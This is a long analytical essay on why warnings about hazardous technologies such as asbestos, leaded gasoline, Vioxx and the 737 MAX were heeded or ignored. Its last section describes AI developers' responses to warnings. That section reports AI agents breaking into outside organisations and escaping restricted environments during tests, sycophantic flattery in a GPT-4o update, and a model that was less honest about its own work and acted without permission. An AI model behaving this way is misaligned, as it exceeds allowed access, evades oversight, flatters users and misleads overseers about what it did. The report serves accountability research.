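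A company may also argue that if it stops, a rival will sell the same product and the harm will continue. This is sometimes true, and it helps explain why DuPont wanted the CFC treaty to bind foreign manufacturers. Merck could not have made this argument about Vioxx, because no other company made the drug.

The pressure to hurry can outlast the reason for it, as it did when the Trinity test went ahead after Germany's surrender.

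### Doubt and control of the research

Manufactured doubt works because science is never completely certain, while the public often wants certainty before it pays for precautions. A company can go on selling its product while the product's safety is disputed, so it only has to prolong the dispute, not prove that the product is safe.

Brush Wellman made beryllium, a metal whose dust can cause lung disease. In the 1980s the company hired public relations specialists to reassure customers, partly by claiming that reports of disease at exposures below the existing limit were unsound. By the late 1990s it was beyond doubt that the limit did not protect workers. Le Menestrel and Rode report that the company then started more research and organized a conference to promote the idea that any new limit should wait for further studies.

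A company can also bias the evidence without falsifying anything, by paying for studies whose methods are unlikely to find harm. Tobacco companies sponsored symposia and published the proceedings, which other authors cited as they would ordinary research, even though symposium papers are typically not peer reviewed. The lead industry paid for nearly all the research on its additive.

Industry funding does not always have this effect. CFC manufacturers, for example, paid for research that eventually supported the case against them. Public funders can also spend little on studying hazards. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3 percent of it on possible hazards.

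If few people have looked for harm, a company can present the lack of evidence as evidence that its product is safe. In 1925 Detroit's health commissioner found no apparent lead poisoning among 170 men who had handled leaded gasoline or the concentrated fluid. Even if all his diagnoses were correct, a group that size would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including no cases if the true poisoning rate were 1.7 percent, or 17,000 per million people.

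### Gaps in regulation

Regulators often depend on the company for information about its product. The FAA, for example, approved the 737 MAX without knowing that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly. In the 1920s, some public health specialists advised the US Bureau of Mines on leaded gasoline while the Ethyl Corporation was paying them as consultants.

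Government agencies can have conflicting duties. Britain's agriculture ministry had to promote the food industry while protecting the public from BSE. The US Department of Energy had to produce nuclear weapons cheaply while protecting workers from beryllium. In both cases, acting on a warning would have made the first duty harder to fulfil.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm, but when the harm takes years to appear, they come too late to change the original decision. When Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, most of the asbestos exposure that led to the claims had happened long before.

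### Warnings that stop at middle management

An engineer typically reports a problem to a manager who has to meet a schedule and a budget. If the manager plays the problem down or does not pass it on, a more senior executive may approve the product without hearing any objection. This happened at Boeing, if Michael Teal's account of approving the MCAS redesign is true.

*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead managers to emphasize whatever information was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An advertising meeting is very different from an aircraft program, but the result suggests that holding managers accountable to their superiors may not bring bad news to the top.

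This explanation fits fewer cases than one might expect, because top executives sometimes knew of the warnings. The Surgeon General wrote directly to the chairman of General Motors about lead, and the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wanted less said about asbestos. Executives may also avoid learning about hazards. Experiments that Le Menestrel and Rode cite show that people tend to avoid information about the ethical side of their decisions.

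### Once the product is on sale

A company that stops selling a product loses its income from that product, and stopping may look like an admission that earlier sales hurt people. Each further year of sales can add to the claims the company might face.

In a commentary on beryllium for the European Environment Agency, Tee Guidotti says companies quickly lock themselves into defending their products because of "fear, denial and risk of loss". He suggests making it easier for them to change course, perhaps by forgiving past liabilities and reducing punitive damages. That might persuade some companies to stop sooner, but it would also weaken their reason to avoid the harm in the first place.

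Companies that use a hazardous material can give it up more easily than companies that make it. Johnson & Johnson dropped CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, 11 years before DuPont agreed to stop producing them.

Manufacturers can change too, though Manville, the former Johns-Manville, did so only after asbestos had bankrupted it. In 1986 it learned of a possible link between its fiberglass and cancer, and soon labeled the product as possibly carcinogenic, despite its lawyers' reluctance. It took nearly five years to establish that the excess of cancers was too small to justify the label. Le Menestrel and Rode say the company benefited from the precaution anyway.

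### How people persuade themselves

Self-serving bias is the tendency to interpret an ambiguous situation in one's own favor. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. A manager may search a warning for flaws but accept reassuring evidence with little scrutiny, and so come to sincerely believe that the product is safe. Merck's quick acceptance of the naproxen explanation looks like an example.

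In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked 139 professional auditors to judge five ambiguous sets of accounts. Auditors who imagined the company had hired them approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

A second experiment tested whether people could set such a bias aside. Pairs of volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company. Each had an agent, and all four received the same information. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters their own estimates of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

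The way agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a good deal for their client, were biased. The agents also underestimated their bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The second experiment had only 56 agents, and $3 is a weak incentive to be accurate. But the agents held their roles for a single session, while many executives spend years defending a product.

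### The drivers in the main cases

Vioxx and OxyContin have separate rows because Merck and Purdue behaved differently. "Unclear" means that the known evidence does not settle the question.

| Case | Profit | Rival or deadline | Control of research or checks | Missing evidence treated as safety | Warning stopped below the top | Product already in use | Sincere belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
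| Leaded gasoline | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Absent | Yes | Partly |
| Asbestos | Yes | Absent | Yes | Yes | Absent | Yes | Early on |
| Thalidomide | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Early on |
| Vioxx | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Absent | Yes | Partly |
| OxyContin | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
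| CFCs | Yes | Partly | Absent | Yes | Absent | Yes | Probably |
| Trinity | Absent | Yes | Yes | Absent | Partly | Absent | Yes |

Profit was a driver in every case in the table except Trinity, where the physicists had a wartime rival and checked their own work in secret. Trinity shows that people can accept a possible catastrophe without expecting to make money. The table cannot show which driver was decisive, because companies that stopped in time may have faced many of the same pressures.

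### Did they know, or had they convinced themselves?

The people in charge in these cases may have known about the harm and accepted it, or they may have persuaded themselves there was none. Internal documents often fit both explanations, because a company that hides a study knows the study looks bad but may sincerely think it is wrong. For example, the asbestos companies suppressed Leroy Gardner's tumor results, but Gardner himself had not thought them conclusive.

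What people do with their own money or safety is better evidence of what they believe. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined managers who turned home loans into securities before the American housing crash. If these managers had known a crash was coming, they should have avoided buying more property for themselves, but they increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, often by buying second homes, and did worse than comparable lawyers and stock analysts. This is good evidence that they did not foresee a general crash, though they may have known that some of the loans they handled were bad.

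Some of the people involved exposed themselves or their families to the hazard, which suggests they believed the risk was small. The Grünenthal employee who gave thalidomide to his pregnant wife must have thought it was safe, and the Trinity physicists would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, but this is weaker evidence because he did it for reporters.

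Self-persuasion also seems the better explanation for Boeing's executives, and for DuPont while forecasts of ozone loss were falling. It probably explains much of Merck's conduct, although the senior researcher who wrote that the risk was "clearly there" was evidently not persuaded. Knowing acceptance fits Purdue after its first guilty plea, when it kept marketing to prescribers it had good reason to suspect. It also fits the asbestos manufacturers by the mid-1960s, and the Johns-Manville doctor who advised against telling men they had asbestosis.

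The two readings call for different remedies. Someone who knowingly accepts harm may stop if the penalty is large enough and likely enough. Purdue's 2007 penalty was too small for that, because OxyContin was soon bringing in far more each year. But someone who sincerely believes a product is safe does not expect to be punished for selling it. Moore and colleagues make this argument about auditors, and doubt that harsher penalties for fraud can remove a bias people do not know they have.

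Financial responsibility can help by giving outsiders a reason to take a warning seriously, as it did with the insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers. Independent judgment may also help, as it seems to have done in the Vioxx trials with outside committees.

Independent judgment would be useful whether a company was misleading others or itself, because it wouldn't depend on the company's own account. Kehoe promised that his company would stop if someone showed real harm, and DuPont made the same promise. But neither agreed in advance on what evidence would count or let an outsider decide when there was enough.

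## When early warnings were heeded

Conditions outside the company, such as whether anyone had to approve the product and whether customers could buy something else, may better explain why some warnings led to action within a few years and others only after half a century. Profit can't explain the difference, because in nearly all the main cases a company stood to profit by continuing.

### How long each warning took

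In the table below, the warning date is that of the earliest known statement or report that others could have checked, even if a company kept it private. A restriction counts as effective if it substantially reduced exposure, whether a government imposed it or the people involved adopted it themselves.

| Case | First credible warning or signal | First effective restriction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
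| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898, Deane's report | 1969, new dust limits | 71 years |
| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1922, Clark's letter | 1976, court upholds the EPA's limits | 54 years |
| OxyContin | 1997, sales notes on crushing and snorting | 2010, tablet that is harder to crush | 13 years |
| 737 MAX | 2012, test pilot's simulator run | 2019, grounding | 6 years |
| Vioxx | 2000, VIGOR results | 2004, withdrawal | 4 years |
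| CFCs (US) | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1978, ban on most spray cans | 4 years |
| Thalidomide (West Germany) | 1959, doctors' reports of nerve damage | 1961, withdrawal | 2 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, letter from Berg's group | 1974, voluntary pause | Under a year |
| Trinity | 1942, Teller's question | None | None |

Other dates are defensible. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the 1925 conference immediately led to a temporary ban on leaded gasoline. Counting that ban would cut that gap to three years, but sales soon resumed. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules would give a gap of 33 years, but they were too narrow and too rarely enforced to count as effective. Even 1969 is a generous date for effective action, because the new limit ignored cancer. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* points to 1998, when Britain decided to ban white asbestos, a century after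 Deane's report.

The gap between warning and action on CFCs is 13 years if we count to the 1987 treaty. CHE counts the benefits of action from that year in its slides. The European Environment Agency also dates the warning to 1974, but acknowledges that people may have missed earlier clues. The gap for thalidomide is only days if we count from Lenz's warning about birth defects, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX less than five months after its first crash.

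The table probably exaggerates the delay between warning and response, because historians look for the earliest warning after a disaster but rarely search the archives of a technology that turned out well. The table also can't show that responses have become faster. OxyContin went on sale in 1996, so its delay could not yet be 50 years long, and products still on sale despite a good warning may not be in any collection of cases.

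### Which conditions went with a short gap

The FDA had to approve drugs before sale, and it kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. But Vioxx, OxyContin and the 737 MAX also needed a regulator's approval and got it, while warnings about CFC spray cans and recombinant DNA drew quick responses without any such requirement. Requiring approval seems to help mainly when the warning reaches the regulator before it approves the product. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but nobody told it about the simulator run.

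Cheap substitutes made it easy to ban CFC spray cans, but who would profit from the switch probably matters more than whether a substitute exists. Alcohol could stop engine knock, mineral wool could replace some asbestos, and most Vioxx patients could have taken older painkillers, yet leaded gasoline, asbestos and Vioxx were all sold despite warnings. A company that filled spray cans could sell the same deodorant with a different gas, whereas the Ethyl Corporation would have lost its market for lead additives to alcohol producers.

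Regulators can also act without a substitute. In the 1970s scientists worried that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, could form carcinogens in the body. No other preservative did everything that nitrites did. As Hansen and Tickner describe, the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal in 1978 but required producers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar compound to block the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens.

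Harm that was quick and easy to trace did not always lead to lasting action. Thalidomide's maker withdrew the drug within days of the public warning about birth defects. Workers who made tetraethyl lead also died quickly and from an obvious cause, but their deaths interrupted sales for less than a year because the companies could say that drivers faced no such danger. The FAA left the 737 MAX in service after its first crash, even though that crash was as visible as the second. People restricted CFCs and recombinant DNA, however, before anyone could identify a victim.

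Restrictions are easier to enforce when there are few producers, as with CFCs, but having few producers doesn't make them more willing to accept restrictions. Vioxx, OxyContin and the 737 MAX each had a single maker and were still sold despite warnings. Recombinant DNA research was scattered across laboratories, and most of them paused when Berg's group asked.

Asbestos victims gained influence late, partly through television. A British government inquiry recommended stricter rules in 1979. In 1982 Yorkshire Television showed a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at an asbestos plant. Critics including Richard Doll, who had linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, called the program unscientific and emotional. But Gee and Greenberg report that the government responded by adopting the inquiry's recommendations, and in 1984 it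 also tightened the exposure limits. Influence did not help the victims of leaded gasoline in the same way. It harmed the children of powerful people too, but parents could not campaign about an injury they didn't know their children had.

The Trinity physicists checked their calculations because they were in danger themselves, though they still went ahead with the test. The directors of General Motors breathed the same street air as everyone else, and those of DuPont lived under the same ozone layer, but their own exposure did not prompt similar checks. People seem to worry about their own safety only when a danger is sudden and severe.

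Every condition therefore has exceptions, and nine cases are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways. A combination fits the cases better than any single condition: the warning came before people depended on the technology, and it reached someone who had the power to stop it and would lose little by doing so. Kelsey's case fits this pattern. The US Surgeon General heard about lead before the first sale but had no legal power to act, and Boeing's warnings never reached the FAA. CFC spray cans are an exception, since they were already in millions of homes. This explanation comes from the same nine cases, so it deserves less trust than one that had correctly predicted the outcome of a new case.

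### The twelve late lessons

The European Environment Agency drew its own conclusions from the 14 histories in its 2001 collection. It found that the gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively was often decades, and in some cases more than a century. Its editors offered twelve lessons, which in short are:

1. Allow for ignorance as well as for known risks.
2. Pay for long-term monitoring and for research into early warnings.
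3. Look for blind spots in the science.
4. Help different disciplines learn from each other.
5. Judge a technology under real working conditions.
6. Examine the claimed benefits as well as the risks.
7. Compare alternatives, and favor diverse and adaptable technologies.
8. Use the knowledge of workers, local people and other non-specialists.
9. Take account of different groups' assumptions and values.
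10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties.
11. Remove institutional obstacles to learning and acting.
12. Act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, instead of analyzing forever.

Many of these are too general to settle a dispute, but the advice on ignorance is practical. Even when nobody knows what harm a chemical might do, people can ask whether it is new, whether it lasts, and whether it spreads. CFCs met all three conditions, so anyone could have worked out in 1930 that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. The editors suggest screening out chemicals that persist and build up in living things, which would make future surprises smaller, though it would not have caught thalidomide or the 737 MAX.

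The agency's cases also include a good warning that had little lasting effect. In the 1960s a British expert committee under Michael Swann foresaw many of the later problems with giving antibiotics to farm animals. Others then weakened its conclusions, and researchers did not follow up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

Nearly all the lessons come from cases in which people did too little, so the lessons tend to favor doing more. In 1976, officials who followed the twelfth lesson would have had good reason to vaccinate everyone in the United States against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

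### Why a catalogue of disasters shows only ignored warnings

Suppose that 1,000 technologies drew credible warnings. People stopped 900 of them early and deployed the other 100, and 20 of those ended in disaster. A historian who studied only the disasters would find an ignored warning in all 20 cases. Those cases would suggest that people always ignore warnings, when in this example they did so 10 percent of the time.

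Now suppose that people stopped only 100 of the technologies and went ahead with 900, of which 180 ended in disaster. The collection would be longer, but every case in it would still involve an ignored warning, so we couldn't tell from it whether people ignore 10 percent of warnings or 90 percent.

This selection effect also makes people who give warnings look more reliable than they are. In the first example, 80 of the 100 technologies that went ahead caused no disaster, but the historian never reads the warnings about them.

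A collection of disasters is still good evidence of *how* people come to ignore warnings, and it proves that they sometimes ignore them even when the evidence is strong. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to list warnings as people made them and follow every one, whatever the outcome. Neither the set of *Late lessons* histories nor AI Impacts' set of cases of restraint was compiled this way, though the two are biased in opposite directions.

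### The search for false alarms

The *Late lessons* editors knew the cases in their first volume were one-sided. According to Hansen and Tickner, they asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but got no suitable ones. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then looked for such cases.

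They searched the literature and interviewed experts until they had 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. To judge each one, they turned first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and then to journals. If expert panels disagreed, they usually did not accept the case as a false positive. The 2013 chapter lists how they classified all 88:

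| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one from 1918, and one of them died. An adviser suggested making a vaccine and stockpiling it until the danger was clearer, but the government set out to vaccinate everyone at once. About 40 million people got the vaccine. By mid-December officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and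 the government stopped the program.

In 1977 the US government required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that it does this by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did much less damage than in 1970.

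Only saccharin and food irradiation were technologies that the government restricted because of a mistaken fear. In the swine flu case, the harm came from a vaccine that the government itself deployed.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox objected that they had counted unproven risks as real. He said they had treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values, statistical associations as proof of cause, and an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Cox (2012) later argued in *Improving Causal Inferences in Risk Analysis* that some published estimates of the health benefits of reducing exposure are demonstrably biased toward false positives.

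In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner replied that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might get somewhat different numbers. They said they had made their criteria as transparent as possible so others could repeat the analysis, and that the large number of cases made them confident in the main finding.

Cox's objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 28 real risks, but it doesn't confirm any more false positives. If a risk on the list lacks good evidence, it only becomes unresolved. Few unresolved cases are ever confirmed as false positives. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, for example, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

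The possible number of false positives therefore depends on the unresolved cases. Confirmed false positives make up about 5 percent of the 88 cases. If every unresolved fear proved groundless, and governments had acted on all of them, the share would be 41 percent. The true figure is probably well below that, since the unresolved cases include BSE, which the agency's first volume treats as a real danger that officials played down. None of these figures measures how often regulators make mistakes, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of regulations.

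The definition also leaves out much of what critics of precaution worry about. An enormously expensive response to a small but real risk never counts as a false positive. Germany's nuclear phase-out could not have been listed even if ten times as many people had died from the resulting coal smoke. The list also omits harm from alarms that regulators rejected. After a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

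Hansen and Tickner suggest that mistaken regulation may do its damage only briefly, because people can catch it quickly. Swine flu fits this, but food irradiation doesn't, since the FDA approved no new uses of it between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. One reason they give for the scarcity of false positives is that American agencies face court challenges and a slow process for making rules, so they rarely regulate on weak evidence. If that is why false positives are scarce, a more precautionary system would probably produce more of them, which weakens their conclusion. Such a system might still be better overall, since false negatives such as lead and asbestos did so much harm, but the four cases can't settle that.

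### Technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher who studies AI governance, describes some of the well over a hundred candidate cases of restraint he has collected. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust.

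Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that were never built. Even when they remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. He is probably right that this selection effect makes history look more reckless than it was.

The main criticism of Maas's list is that many of the technologies failed for technical or economic reasons. Electric cars are a doubtful example. They sold about as well as gasoline cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries could not take a car far enough. Maas himself says that nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned partly because of their cost, and that French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among the country's elite.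 Neither case shows that anyone gave up a useful technology because of a warning.

He concedes much of this. By his account, restraint came from genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". The abandoned nuclear weapons programs are among the more interesting cases, because the bomb worked and other countries had it. But a government might drop such a program because it was expensive or because an ally promised protection, and the count alone doesn't show whether a program ended for these reasons or from fear of the weapon itself.

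## What frontier AI developers have done when warned

Since 2019, frontier AI developers have released, restricted, delayed or withdrawn models after specific warnings about them. Most of these decisions came in the second half of 2026. The developers have usually explained their decisions, unlike many of the governments that dropped nuclear weapons programs, but few outsiders can check the explanations.

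### Early episodes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but withheld the full version because its researchers feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The company then released larger and larger versions, found no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model that November.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening users. Microsoft kept it online but limited conversations to five turns.

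Anthropic held back its first model, Claude, for about six months. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so by waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a release that went wrong. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

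The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. OpenAI combines scores from several sources, and for this update it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the added ratings and other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

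Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, felt this one's behavior was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no pre-launch test measured it.

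OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It launched the update, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' warning was vague and not comparable to the 20 heart attacks in VIGOR. But the evidence for releasing the update was also weaker than it looked, because a trial that measures whether people like a model is bad at detecting that it tries too hard to please them, and OpenAI had trained the update on similar feedback. The testers' unease was therefore the best evidence OpenAI had of this fault. Asking more people to work out what felt wrong would have delayed the update slightly and might well have identified the problem.

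OpenAI withdrew the model in four days, whereas Merck took four years to withdraw Vioxx. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers and the company still had the old version, so it could replace the model without taking ChatGPT away from users. It could not have recalled a model that users had already downloaded.

The company promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials went well and the only evidence of a fault was testers' impressions.

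### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at three other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude model had hacked three organizations. Meta's Muse model had broken into one company, and Google's Gemini had broken into three.

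OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models in its research systems for tasks that involved running code or accessing the internet, then let the work resume case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

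This pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI pointed out that the pause did not cover all research and training, or any of the products customers were using.

OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had an adequate defense but had not applied it to its own research. Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

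Anthropic wrote on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he did not seem to think the whole industry needed to slow down.

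### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with limits

OpenAI's next warning came from its own evaluations. The company's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities, and its top level is "Critical." A model reaches that level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

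On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that its safeguards were good enough for a release. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI cited its own tests to support the decision. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra, though other filters might have stopped it. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

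The limits make sense because they apply to the ability that triggered the warning, and defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI had also defined the danger level before it had a model that might reach it, whereas Kehoe and DuPont promised to stop without ever defining the level of danger that would require it. But OpenAI itself wrote the definition, carried out the evaluation and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It planned to have government agencies and outside safety groups test the model too, but the decision to release it was still OpenAI's, whereas Boeing had needed the FAA's approval for the MAX.

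### A second pause, and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, under new security requirements. About three weeks later, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and it again paused training of its most capable models.

This time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart on October 23.

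The second pause was useful because it uncovered serious weaknesses, but they also show that the August repairs were incomplete. No outsider had to agree before OpenAI resumed the work. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found other vulnerabilities in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

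During the pause, OpenAI also scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* for The Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

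*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the release, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it to concentrate on making later models safer. OpenAI expected those models to be even more capable.

OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat faults like these two as reasons to block a launch, and this time it listened to its testers. The decision cost the company less than it might have, because it had started releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling that model. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, with AI executives due to meet President Trump the next day. The episode weakens the reassurance OpenAI had offered by calling GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, because whatever had improved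 that model's behavior did not fully carry over to the next version.

### Anthropic's delays in the autumn

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which disclosed three decisions that some reports conflated.

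Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on both measures. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

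The first two decisions followed from specific shortcomings that Anthropic had found. The third is weaker evidence of how the company responds to warnings, because it concerned a model that did not yet exist, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The training delay was at least six weeks, which is significant because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

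*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced the delay. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. The delay may have been partly a response to this pressure, though Amodei presented it as a matter of higher standards.

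Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release new models in recent months, so the pause on general releases was recent. It was still in force when Amodei published the essay.

### Written promises to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition resembles the old argument that stopping does little good if a rival carries on. That worry is reasonable in a close race, but that is also when a company is most tempted to ignore a warning.

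OpenAI has promised that if it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, which could mean slowing or stopping. It cites the August pause as proof that it meant this. The promise leaves the company much freedom, since it decides which risks are unacceptable and what response is appropriate.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

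Anthropic's newer measures are also voluntary. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments. For example, he wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days.

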